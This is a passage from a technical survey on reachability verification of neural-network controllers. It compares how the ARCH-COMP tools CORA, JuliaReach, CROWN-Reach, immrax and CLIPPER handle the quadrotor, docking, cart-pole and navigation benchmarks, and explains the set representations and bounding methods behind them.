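CORA and JuliaReach, which Wang and colleagues placed in the range-only group, prove all three cases, so a tool can verify these controllers without carrying the initial state through the whole loop. JuliaReach still uses Taylor models for the plant but passes zonotopes through the network. CROWN-Reach takes its plant analysis from Flow\* and bounds the network above and below by linear functions, which it combines symbolically with the Taylor models. immrax here follows polytopes along a central trajectory, and its proofs apply to a loop without sample-and-hold, as in the car-following problem.

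The ReLU controller was the hardest to verify. JuliaReach's developers write that its approximation error is "hard to tame" with their approach. They split the initial box into 240 pieces (4 × 4 × 3 × 5, one factor for each state variable) and analyzed each piece separately. The 66 seconds are the total for running these analyses one after another. The same proof had taken 232 seconds a year earlier, before the software libraries for Taylor models were rewritten to run faster. CROWN-Reach split only the position and the velocity, into 4 × 3 pieces.

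The two tasks differ in more than the activation function, so this does not show that ReLU networks are harder to verify than smooth ones. The ReLU controller's task lasts four times as long, and its initial box is over 400 times larger in volume. JuliaReach divided that box into pieces measuring 0.025 by 0.025 by 0.033 by 0.02, which are nearly the same size as the other task's entire initial box, at 0.02 by 0.02 by 0.03 by 0.02.

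## Quadrotor, spacecraft and cart-pole: how large an initial set can be certified

Three other ARCH-COMP problems are harder to verify with flowpipes than the oscillating cart. For each, one tool's proof covers only a smaller box of initial states than the problem specifies.

The quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors. Its twelve state variables are three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. It starts exactly level and without rotation, but each position and velocity may be off by 0.4 in either direction. The altitude has to settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds, so the range of possible altitudes must shrink from 0.8 to 0.12 or less.

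In the docking problem, one spacecraft approaches another in two dimensions. Its speed must never exceed 0.2 + 2nd, where d is the distance between them and n is 0.001027, so the limit falls as they get closer. The cart-pole problem is to balance a pole on a cart that moves along a rail. From 8 to 10 seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero.

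| | Quadrotor | Docking | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncertain at the start | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Initial ranges | ±0.4 for each position and velocity | positions 70 to 106, velocities ±0.28 | position and angle ±0.1, both velocities ±0.05 |
| Time between readings | 0.1 s | 1 s | 0.02 s |
| Readings in the whole run | 50 | 40 | 500 |

Sasaki and colleagues list the following results for 2026. The fourth tool, immrax, has no result for any of the three problems.

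| | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s (1,024 pieces) | unknown; proof for ±0.004, 10 s |
| Docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown; proof for velocities of ±0.14, 7 s |
| Cart-pole | proof for a box 40% as wide, 227 s | unknown, 6 s | no result |

CROWN-Reach's developers call their last instance "Balancing", which appears to be the cart-pole.

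### Zonotopes

JuliaReach passes zonotopes through the network, and CORA uses a generalisation of them. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₚ, called generators:

Z = { c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ : every ζⱼ lies between −1 and 1 }.

A box is the special case where each generator points along one axis. With more generators, or slanted ones, the set can have more faces and represent relations between variables, but it is always convex and symmetric about its centre.

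The main advantage of zonotopes is that linear maps cause no error. If a tool multiplies the state by a matrix W and adds a vector b, the new set has centre Wc + b and generators Wg₁ to Wgₚ. In the rotating-square example, the tool rotates the two generators and gets the rotated square itself rather than a larger box around it, which avoids the wrapping effect. The weights and biases of a network layer are also a map of this kind, so only the activation functions need an approximation.

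Suppose that the input to a ReLU neuron is z = 0.2 + 0.5ζ₁ − 0.3ζ₂. It ranges from −0.6 to 1, so the neuron is sometimes active and sometimes not. For an input range from l to u with zero inside it, the standard enclosure is a band around a line with slope u/(u − l):

ReLU(z) ∈ uz/(u − l) + e ± e, where e = −ul / (2(u − l)).

Here the slope is 0.625 and e is 0.1875, which gives the output

0.3125 + 0.3125ζ₁ − 0.1875ζ₂ + 0.1875ζ₃.

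The new variable ζ₃ represents the approximation error. The output still depends on ζ₁ and ζ₂, so later layers can cancel these terms against the outputs of other neurons. However, the range is looser: this expression can fall to −0.375, although a ReLU's output is never negative. If the input range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is exactly linear and adds no error.

### Polynomial zonotopes

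A band around a line fits a bent function poorly when the input range is wide. CORA therefore uses polynomial zonotopes, whose coefficients may be multiplied together. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the method and illustrate the definition with this set in the plane:

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁, with α₁, α₂ and β₁ between −1 and 1.

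In general, each generator is multiplied by its own product of powers of the α's. Kochdumper and colleagues call the α's dependent factors, because changing one affects several terms. Each β is an independent factor that occurs in a single term, and the β terms together form an ordinary zonotope. A linear map again transforms the centre and the generators exactly and does not change the exponents.

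The example is no longer symmetric. The first coordinate runs from 8 to 10 at the set's highest level, 8, and from 2 to 4 at its lowest level, 0. The whole set extends from 0 to 10 in that coordinate, so a symmetric set with these dimensions would have to run from 0 to 2 at the lowest level.

For each neuron, the method replaces the activation function by a quadratic polynomial and adds the error. For ReLU, one formula uses the parabola that touches zero at l and equals u at u, which is u(z − l)²/(u − l)². For the neuron above, the error interval of this parabola is 0.18 wide, compared with 0.375 for the line. The output, with rounded coefficients, is

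0.200 + 0.313α₁ − 0.188α₂ + 0.098α₁² − 0.117α₁α₂ + 0.035α₂² + 0.090β₁.

The line is sometimes the better approximation. On a range from −1 to 9, where the function is almost straight, the line's error interval is 0.9 wide and the parabola's is 1.87. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest computing several approximations and keeping the one with the smallest error.

For sigmoid and tanh neurons, fitting the polynomial to ten sample points by least squares usually gives the best results. To bound the error, the tool measures it at closely spaced points and, like ReachNN, adds an allowance for how much it could change between them (0.001 in the experiments). On the range from −2 to 2, the quadratic term vanishes by symmetry, so the fit to a sigmoid is the line 0.5 + 0.205z, with an error of about ±0.03. An older rule for zonotopes takes the smaller of the two slopes at the ends of the range, which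 gives 0.5 + 0.105z and an error of ±0.17.

### Why the number of terms has to be cut

These sets grow quickly because, in a zonotope, every sigmoid neuron adds a generator for its error. The quadrotor's network has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons each, so one reading adds 192 generators, and 50 would add 9,600.

Polynomial zonotopes grow much faster, because squaring a sum multiplies each of its terms by every other. Six uncertain variables give six terms at the start. One layer of quadratic neurons can turn these into 27 different products of the α's, two layers into 209, and three layers into 3,002. The second reading would start from polynomials of degree 8 and end with ones of degree 64, which can have about 131 million terms in six variables. With four uncertain variables instead of six, three layers produce at most 494 products.

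A tool therefore merges terms with identical exponents and then reduces the set. It keeps the largest generators, encloses the small ones in a simple shape such as a box, and gives that shape new independent factors. Trapiello and colleagues describe this as a limit on the number of symbols, which fixes the amount of computation per step in advance. The result still contains the original set, but the replaced terms lose their connection to the other variables, and the simple shapes reintroduce the wrapping effect.

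A milder option is to use lines instead of parabolas in some layers, since lines create no new products. For aircraft-advisory networks with six layers, Kochdumper and colleagues used parabolas in the first two layers and lines in the rest. They leave automating this choice for each layer to future work.

### What a change of set costs

Many tools analyse the plant with one kind of set and the network with another, so they have to convert the set twice at every reading. These conversions can lose information, and the loss builds up over repeated cycles. Suppose the controller from the earlier example, u = −x, runs in a loop where x again starts between −1 and 1 and the next state is x + 0.1u. Every trajectory shrinks by 10 per cent per cycle, so the true range after 50 cycles is ±0.005. If a conversion keeps only the range of u, the computed range instead grows by 10 per cent per cycle, to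 about ±117.

Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, reduce this loss in JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models for the plant. Their example is a state with two components:

x₁ = 1.7 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.6s₁²
x₂ = 1.2 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ + 0.6s₂²

The linear terms become the generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). Each squared term ranges from 0 to 0.6, so the tool replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3. This shifts the centre to (2, 1.5) and adds the generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). The zonotope contains every state of the Taylor model but does not preserve its curvature.

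In the opposite direction, a zonotope with many generators has no exact equivalent among Taylor models of this form. The usual solution was to enclose it in a box, which discards every relation between the variables. Schilling and colleagues instead use zonotopes with one slanted generator for each dimension and one generator along each axis. The slanted generators become the linear part of a Taylor model and the axis-aligned ones become its error interval, so this conversion is exact.

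They also keep the state's Taylor model. The tool uses the zonotope only to compute the commands, which it then attaches to the existing model for the next control period. The conversion therefore preserves the relations among the state variables, including the nonlinear terms.

The commands enter the new Taylor model with their own variables, so the tool no longer tracks which command belongs to which state. Trapiello and colleagues criticize the method for this, noting that it keeps linear relations when it converts the sets but loses those between the network's input and output. In the small loop above, where the relation between input and output is the only one, the computed range would still grow.

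The method nevertheless solved every neural-network problem in the 2021 competition, which Schilling and colleagues say no tool had done before. On the unicycle problem, it took 93 seconds with the initial box split into 24 pieces. NNV, which loses many of the relations between plant and network, ran out of memory on the same problem. Sherlock, which uses one kind of set throughout, didn't need to split the box but took 526 seconds.

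CORA avoids the conversion because it uses polynomial zonotopes for both the plant and the network. The network's output contains the same factors α as the state it was computed from, and these factors remain shared when the two are combined. In the small loop, the state would be α, the command −α and the next state 0.9α. This connects each command with the current state, but not necessarily with the initial one, which fits Wang and colleagues' placement of CORA in the range-only group.

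Kochdumper and colleagues also point out that the error part of a Taylor model is a box, whereas that of a polynomial zonotope is a zonotope, which can turn with the dynamics. In their comparison, CORA verified the ReLU version of the oscillating cart in 13 seconds, while JuliaReach took 2,040. For the unicycle, CORA took 3 seconds and JuliaReach 93. The comparison is rough because the times for the other tools come from earlier papers and were measured on different computers. CORA failed on one small tanh controller that POLAR verified in 3 seconds.

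### The quadrotor

The quadrotor has the most state variables of the three problems, and the tools' results differ most on it. CORA verifies the full box in 33 seconds. On the same plant and controller, JuliaReach can prove the requirement only if each of the six uncertain variables starts within 0.004 of zero. Its certified box is a hundred times smaller than CORA's in each direction and 10¹² times smaller in volume.

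One reason may be that JuliaReach's developers set it to keep only terms that are linear in the state variables, so any product of two deviations goes into the error interval. The quadrotor's equations contain many such products, for example of a rotation rate and a velocity. Shrinking the box reduces this nonlinear part much faster than the linear part. The product of two deviations of 0.4 is 0.16, which is 40 per cent of either one, while the product of two deviations of 0.004 is 0.000016, which is only 0.4 per cent of either.

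Splitting the box into smaller pieces has the same effect, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Covering the full box with pieces of the size that JuliaReach can certify would take 100⁶, or 10¹², analyses. At 10 seconds each, running them one after another would take more than 300,000 years. CROWN-Reach used only 1,024 pieces because its method can handle larger ones. It divided each of the three positions into eight parts and one velocity into two, and left the other two velocities undivided. Dividing each of the six variables into eight parts would have produced 262,144 pieces.

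The six variables that start at exactly zero don't add to this count, but they add equations to every step. They also soon become uncertain, because the network tilts the quadrotor by an amount that depends on the uncertain position and velocity.

### Docking

No tool in the 2026 competition verified the docking problem, even though it has only four variables and a linear plant. If the thrust stays constant for a second, a matrix gives the state at the end of that second, so a zonotope can enclose the spacecraft's possible states from one reading to the next with almost no error. The network is also standard, with two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons.

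Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. Most tools test whether a set lies inside a box or on one side of a plane. Here they have to compare a speed, √(vₓ² + v_y²), with a limit that depends on distance, which is also a square root. A tool can calculate the highest speed and the shortest distance in the set separately and compare them, but this can combine a speed and a distance that never occur together.

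CORA's developers describe a different problem, in which their simulations look stable but the computed set "explodes over time". Testing the requirement differently would not help with such a set. Since the plant is linear, the growth must come mainly from enclosing the network over a wide range of positions and from the repeated reductions.

The initial box also leaves little room for over-approximation error. At its closest corner, both positions are 70, so the distance is 99.0 and the speed limit is 0.403. With both velocities at 0.28, the speed is 0.396. If an over-approximation widens the velocities by 2 per cent before the spacecraft has slowed down or moved away, it will overlap the unsafe set at that corner, even if every real trajectory is safe.

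JuliaReach's partial proof fits this explanation. It keeps the full range of positions and halves the range of velocities to ±0.14, so the highest initial speed is 0.198. The margin at the closest corner grows from 0.007 to 0.205. JuliaReach's developers also report simulations that indicate the controller is correct, and say their tool is not precise enough to prove this for the full box.

### The cart-pole and the certified noise level

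The cart-pole requires the longest chain of computations, with 500 readings in 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues think that such frequent control steps may make the computed sets more conservative, and that this is why most tools fail.

The narrow target makes verification harder still, because the errors that the tool adds at each reading must fit within ±0.001 even after the initial uncertainty has died out. If the controller halved any deviation every second, for example, it would remove only 1.4 per cent in one period of 0.02 seconds. An error e added at every reading would then build up to about 73e, the level at which the controller removes as much per period as the tool adds. To stay within 0.001, e would have to be below 0.000014. The errors of a quadratic fit to a wide neuron are thousands of times larger, although they are errors in the neuron's output and not directly in the state.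 The tool can succeed only if the ranges inside the network also become very narrow as the pole settles.

CORA achieves this from a box 40 per cent as wide as the stated one in every direction. The cart's position and the pole's angle may be off by up to 0.04, and the two velocities by up to 0.02. The smaller box has 2.6 per cent of the stated box's volume.

The 40 per cent is a certified noise level: for any initial error up to that size, in any combination of the four variables, the controller is proven to bring the pole and cart into the target range and keep them there. This is a lower bound on the error the controller tolerates, and the actual limit might be 45 per cent, 100 per cent or several times the stated box. The 2026 results contain no upper bound, because CORA's developers report no violating trajectory for the full box and CROWN-Reach returned "unknown". The results also don't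 show that 40 per cent is the largest box CORA could certify, since the developers published only this one reduced size.

A certified level can be far below the controller's real tolerance. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach proved that the controller tolerates errors of 0.004. CORA's proof for 0.4 shows that the real tolerance is at least a hundred times that. Both proofs are correct, but the lower figure reflects the limits of one tool with one set of parameters. Comparing two controllers by their certified levels can therefore mislead if different tools produced the figures, or if one network is easier to enclose.

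A single percentage also doesn't show how much each side of the initial box was shrunk. CORA's developers shrank all four sides equally, while JuliaReach's developers kept the docking problem's full position ranges and shrank only the velocity ranges. If a spacecraft has a poor position sensor and a good speed sensor, the second kind of proof is more useful than one for an equally large box of the original proportions. Anyone using a certified box therefore has to check, for each variable, that the initial state will lie within the certified range given the expected error.

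### Chebyshev polynomials

Better polynomial approximations of the activation functions can raise certified levels. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) still uses polynomial zonotopes to represent sets and changes only these approximations. A Taylor polynomial matches a function and its derivatives at a single point, whereas a Chebyshev interpolant matches the function's values at several points across the interval, spaced more densely towards the ends, so it stays accurate throughout.

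For a sigmoid, the difference becomes decisive on wide ranges. The function is smooth for all real inputs, but as a function of complex numbers it has poles at ±πi, where its denominator is zero. A Taylor series around zero converges only up to the distance of the nearest pole, about 3.14. On the range from −4 to 4, adding more terms therefore makes the approximation worse. Xie and Alanwar give the largest errors on this range:

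| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 0.010 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The effect on whole systems was measured by running the same program twice with the same sets, reduction and time steps, changing only the polynomials, and enlarging the initial box until the computation failed. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials made the largest workable box 7 to 22 per cent wider for a pendulum and two damped oscillators, and 5 per cent wider for the car-following problem. The two versions gave identical results for plants with purely polynomial equations and no network, as the theory predicts.

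The largest gains came on the oscillating cart with its sigmoid and tanh controllers. At the published box, both versions prove the requirement, and their sets agree to eight digits. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor version can complete the run for boxes up to 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With the tanh controller, the limits are 108 and 181 times. Completing the run means only that the computed set does not blow up. If the state must also stay between −2 and 2, as in the competition's "stay" task, the two versions certify the same box, because at that size the real trajectories already reach those bounds. The Chebyshev version therefore certifies a larger box only when the Taylor version's computed set blows up at a size where the real trajectories still meet the requirement.

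The gains are also far smaller than the differences in the table of errors. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to storing errors in a box that the program recomputes at every step, so the wrapping effect limits both versions. Their first runs had shown initial boxes 33 to 38 per cent wider for some of these systems, but the advantage fell to between 9 and 22 per cent after they gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds as well.

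The figures also do not carry over directly to CORA. Kochdumper and colleagues already fit the sigmoid by least squares over the whole range instead of using a Taylor expansion, so CORA's polynomials for the network differ from those Xie and Alanwar compare against. Xie and Alanwar's proofs also cover only a discrete approximation of the plant, computed with one fixed formula per time step, and not the times in between. A proof for the continuous system would need extra error terms, which they describe but leave out of the experiments. They did not test the quadrotor, the docking problem or the cart-pole.

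## A robot that must pass an obstacle: splitting the initial set and training for verification

The navigation problem in ARCH-COMP has both parts of a reach-avoid specification. A robot starts near (3, 3) and has to be near the origin 6 seconds later. A square obstacle lies on the straight line between the two points, and the robot must never enter it. The problem comes with two controllers that have the same structure but were trained differently, to show how much training can ease verification.

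The state consists of the robot's position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed ν. Sasaki and colleagues give the equations as

x′ = ν cos θ, y′ = ν sin θ, θ′ = u₁, ν′ = u₂.

Every 0.2 seconds, the network reads all four variables and sets the turning rate u₁ and the acceleration u₂, each between −1 and 1. A run therefore has 30 readings.

| | x | y | Heading and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial set | 2.9 to 3.1 | 2.9 to 3.1 | exactly 0 |
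| Obstacle, at all times | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | any |
| Goal, at 6 s | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | any |

The robot starts at rest and faces away from the goal, so it has to turn or reverse. At the first reading, only its position is uncertain, but the network's command depends on that position. If the turning rate varies by 0.5 across the initial box, for example, the headings are spread over 0.1 radians at the next reading. The computed set may be at most five times as wide at the end as at the start, and it must avoid the obstacle on the way.

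Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. The "standard" controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. Training for the "robust" controller replaced each state with a set of possible states around it and adjusted the weights using the whole set.

### Linear bound propagation

CROWN-Reach and immrax analyse the network by linear bound propagation. This method computes two linear functions of the input, one that never exceeds the network's output and one that never falls below it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the version on which CROWN-Reach is based. If the input z of a ReLU neuron ranges from l to u, with zero in between, then

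αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line connects the function's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the tool can set. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, both lines coincide with the function.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the calculation. Let x lie between −2 and 2, and let the output be

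N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

The output is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron by [0, 3] and the second by [0, 2], and subtracting the second interval from the first gives [−2, 3].

For linear bounds, the first neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, so its upper line is 0.75x + 1.5. The second neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so its upper line is 0.5x + 1. The lower lines are α₁(x + 1) and α₂x. An upper bound on N needs the upper line of the first neuron, which has a positive weight, and the lower line of the second, which has a negative one:

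N(x) ≤ 0.75x + 1.5 − α₂x.

With α₂ = 1, the right-hand side can be as large as 2. With α₂ = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.5 everywhere. The lower bound works the same way:

N(x) ≥ α₁(x + 1) − 0.5x − 1.

This can fall to −1 if α₁ = 1 but only to −0.5 if α₁ = 0.5.

| Method | Computed range of N |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 3] |
| Linear bounds, both lower slopes 1 | [−1, 2] |
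| Zonotope with the band from the previous section | [−0.75, 2] |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| True range | [0, 1] |

The tool searches for good slopes by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any time without losing the guarantee.

For a deeper network, the tool works backward from the output, layer by layer. At each ReLU layer, it replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. Linear layers add no error. Each neuron's lines depend on its input range, which the tool can find by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one pass to that needed for a gradient, and a graphics processor can run the pass for many input boxes at once.

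### From linear bounds to a flowpipe

CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds on the network with Flow\*'s Taylor models of the plant. Its developers are still preparing a paper on the details, but the two-neuron network shows how such a combination can work.

Suppose that at some reading the state is x = −1 + s, with s between −1 and 1. The first neuron's input then ranges from −1 to 1, and the second neuron is always off. Choosing 0.5 as the lower slope makes the two lines parallel:

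0.5x + 0.5 ≤ N(x) ≤ 0.5x + 1.

The command is therefore 0.5x + 0.75 with an error of at most 0.25. Substituting the Taylor model of the state gives

u = 0.25 + 0.5s + [−0.25, 0.25],

which is itself a Taylor model, so the flowpipe can continue as it did for the oscillating cart.

The best slope for bounding the network alone is not always the best for bounding the closed loop. Giving the lower line a slope of 0 would produce the exact output range, [0, 1], whereas the parallel lines give [−0.5, 1]. But the parallel lines keep more of the command's dependence on the state, which later steps can use to cancel terms. immrax's polytope method, which also uses CROWN, always gives the two lines the same slope.

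### Splitting

If the computed set is too large, a tool can split the initial box, as JuliaReach did for the oscillating cart. The requirement holds for the whole box if it holds for every piece, and fails if any piece violates it.

Smaller pieces give tighter bounds partly because fewer neurons switch between on and off within each piece. In the two-neuron example, a cut at x = 0 leaves both neurons on throughout the right half, where N(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1 exactly. In the left half, the best linear bounds give [0, 1]. Together, the two halves give the exact range, whereas the best bounds for the undivided interval were [−0.5, 1.5]. Interval arithmetic gains less from the same cut. It still returns [−1, 3] for the right half because it treats the two neurons' inputs as independent, although both depend on the same x.

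Splitting also makes the plant's curved functions easier to enclose. cos θ varies by 0.079 over headings within 0.4 radians of zero but by only 0.020 over headings within 0.2 radians, so halving the range reduces the variation to about a quarter.

As with the quadrotor, splitting several variables multiplies the computation, because each part of one variable has to be combined with every part of the others. CROWN-Reach verified the standard navigation controller by dividing x into 40 parts and y into 16, which makes 640 pieces.

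### Branch and bound

A uniform grid wastes computation wherever a larger piece would have passed. Branch and bound avoids this by splitting only the pieces that fail. The tool keeps a list of open boxes, starting with the whole input box. It computes bounds for each open box, removes the box if the bounds prove the requirement, and otherwise replaces it with two halves. When the list is empty, the tool has proved the requirement for the whole input box.

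Suppose only one corner of a square is difficult, and pieces there must be 1/32 as wide as the square in each direction. A uniform grid needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 pieces. If the half away from the corner passes after every cut, branch and bound needs ten cuts and ends with 11 pieces. This advantage disappears if the whole square is equally difficult.

Which side the tool cuts also matters. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. A rule that often works better is to multiply each side's length by its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product. If the bound changes by 3 per unit of x and by 0.2 per unit of y, and the box is 0.2 wide and 1 high, the products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the tool cuts x, although x is the shorter side.

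The tool can also split on a neuron instead of an input variable. One case assumes that the neuron's input is positive and the other that it is negative, so the neuron is linear in both. The bounds may improve little unless they use this assumption. In the example, suppose x + 1 is at most zero. The first neuron is off, so N(x) = −ReLU(x), and the lower bound is −0.5x − 1. Over the full range of x this falls to −2, but only at x = 2, which the assumption rules out. To use the assumption, the tool chooses a positive number β and adds β(x + 1) to the bound. This term is never positive when x + 1 is at most zero, so the sum remains a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5 the sum is −0.5 for every x.

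In Li and colleagues' procedure, the tool first searches for a violation by following gradients from many starting points. It then computes bounds in a single pass without splitting, and starts branch and bound only if this fails. During branch and bound, it also looks for violations in the smaller boxes. If the time limit expires while boxes remain unresolved, the verdict is inconclusive.

### The navigation results of 2026

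All four tools in the 2026 competition verified the robust controller, but only two verified the standard one.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s (640 pieces) | 22 s (25 pieces) |
| immrax | no result | 33 s (225 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |

CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, took 181 times as long to verify the standard controller as the robust one. Its developers report that they could verify the standard controller only with recursive splitting, in which the tool cuts pieces again as needed.

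CROWN-Reach includes branch and bound, but for this problem its developers specified uniform grids to split the initial set, with pieces of 0.005 by 0.0125 for the standard controller and 0.04 by 0.04 for the robust one. The standard controller needed about 26 times as many pieces but only six times as much computing time, because the tool analyses pieces in parallel. As in the other problems, immrax's proof is for a loop without sample-and-hold.

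The plant, initial set, specification and network size are the same in both columns, so the difference between the columns must come from the weights. But we can't tell from one pair of controllers how large the effect of set-based training usually is.

### CLIPPER: one graph for the whole loop

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use linear bounds for the plant as well as the network. Their tool, CLIPPER, copies the network and the plant once for every time step (30 times for the navigation problem) and connects the copies into one graph. Linear bound propagation can then run from the last state back to the first, so the bounds keep the relations between variables and between time steps.

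This requires linear bounds for functions such as ν cos θ. CLIPPER places a grid over the relevant speeds and headings and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. Flat triangles between neighbouring points form a lower and an upper surface, with the true function between them. CLIPPER then replaces each surface with a single plane. The lower plane can have any tilt, and CLIPPER moves it down until no stored lower value lies beneath it. The plane then lies below the whole lower surface, and therefore below the function.

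A single plane can fit badly, so CLIPPER can cut the grid at any time step and compute new planes for each part. For the robot, it could divide the possible headings at step 15 into two ranges and continue from each separately. A tool that splits only the initial set must start with pieces small enough to remain manageable at step 15. CLIPPER can also split neurons. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the bound, then makes the most promising one.

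Akinwande and colleagues tested later cuts on the unicycle and on a problem of controlling a rigid body's orientation. With the same number of pieces, allowing cuts at every step made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting only the initial set. The computation took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

By default, CLIPPER first computes a box for each time step from the previous box, which is fast but loses the relations between variables. It runs bounds through the whole graph only for the steps where the boxes fail to prove the requirement.

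### What CLIPPER can verify

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, after converting every plant to discrete time. After the conversion, eight of the 12 specifications hold, and the table gives the seconds each tool needed to prove them. The table omits one of the five tools, OVERTVerify, which resembles OvertPoly. Both translate the loop into a mixed-integer linear program and accept only ReLU controllers.

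| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | no proof | 12.0 |
| Oscillating cart, stay | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | no proof | 562 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | no proof | no proof | 3,941 |
| Orientation control | 3.5 | no proof | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
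| Docking | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard | 865 | 265 | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust | 106 | 7.4 | no proof | no proof | unsupported |

CLIPPER proves six of the eight, more than any other tool in the comparison. But for navigation, CORA is three times as fast on the standard controller and 14 times as fast on the robust one. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes. When the robot turns, the set of possible positions turns with it, and the boxes must grow to contain it, which is called the wrapping effect. CLIPPER compensates with more splitting, which takes time.

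CLIPPER also had no need to split neurons for the controllers in this test, since most of the error came from the plant. In the unicycle problem, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons could be either on or off during the first pass. The results therefore support splitting the enclosures of the plant but don't show whether combining this with neuron splits is useful.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER with a larger network on an emergency-braking system that estimates distance from images. An earlier study had divided the system's state space into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER, together with a simple braking-distance argument that ignores the network, settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 undecided.

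### What discrete time changes

The times in this table are not directly comparable with the competition's, and neither are the proofs. CLIPPER's time model replaces the differential equation with the Euler formula,

next state = state + δ · (rate of change at the start of the step),

where δ is the length of the step. CROWN-Reach has no discrete mode, so Akinwande and colleagues modified its code for the comparison. The modified version fails on problems that the original verifies in continuous time, including both navigation controllers.

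Changing the model can even reverse the correct answer. The oscillating cart provably reaches its target in continuous time with both the sigmoid and the tanh controller, but in the discrete version neither controller meets the requirement. The spring moves the cart's position and velocity around a circle, and with steps of 0.5 seconds, the Euler formula enlarges that circle by about 12 per cent per step. After ten steps the circle is three times as large, and the weight inside the cart is far too weak to compensate.

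The same calculation casts doubt on the 1-second step that Akinwande and colleagues list in the table for the cart's "stay" task. With that step, the Euler formula takes the cart from the centre of the initial box to a position of about −2.7 after three steps, outside the permitted range of −2 to 2. Yet CLIPPER and four other tools report proofs, so the experiments presumably used a shorter step.

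For the navigation problem, a discrete proof also leaves the time between steps unchecked, the same gap that Clavière and colleagues criticised in the collision-avoidance analysis. At a speed of 1, the robot could cut across a corner of the obstacle to a depth of 0.1 between two recorded positions.

### Training with the verifier in the loop

Set-based training prepares a controller for verification without running a verifier on the whole loop. Other methods compute reachable sets during training and use them to adjust the controller.

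*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. After each change to the controller, its method computes a flowpipe with ReachNN and derives two scores. The safety score is the squared distance between the flowpipe and the unsafe set, or minus the size of their overlap if they meet. The goal score is the size of the flowpipe's overlap with the goal, or minus the squared distance between them if they don't overlap. The controller is trained to make both scores positive.

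ReachNN provides no formula for how these scores depend on the controller's parameters θ. The method therefore shifts the parameters by a small amount p in both directions, computes a flowpipe for each, and estimates the slope of a score d as

(d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p.

A positive goal score means only that the flowpipe touches the goal, which doesn't prove that every trajectory gets there. After training, the method divides the initial set into equal pieces, keeps those for which it can prove the whole requirement, and divides the rest again. For one oscillator controller, it certified 60 per cent of the initial set. It certified the whole set for a controller trained with a different score, based on the work needed to move one set onto another.

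On a small car-following problem, training took about 60 updates, compared with 13,600 for a standard reinforcement-learning method. However, each update takes far more computation. For the oscillator, whose network has only two hidden neurons, an update took 86 to 115 seconds, and the whole training took well over an hour. The method can also stall if the controller's output changes very steeply with the state, because the over-approximation is then so large that a small change in the parameters may not affect the computed set.

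The verdict on both reinforcement-learning controllers was "unknown", but simulations suggest they were faulty. In 500 runs of the oscillator, about a fifth failed to reach the goal. The controllers trained with the verifier reached it every time, so in this comparison they were better as well as easier to verify.

### Training for a fast verifier

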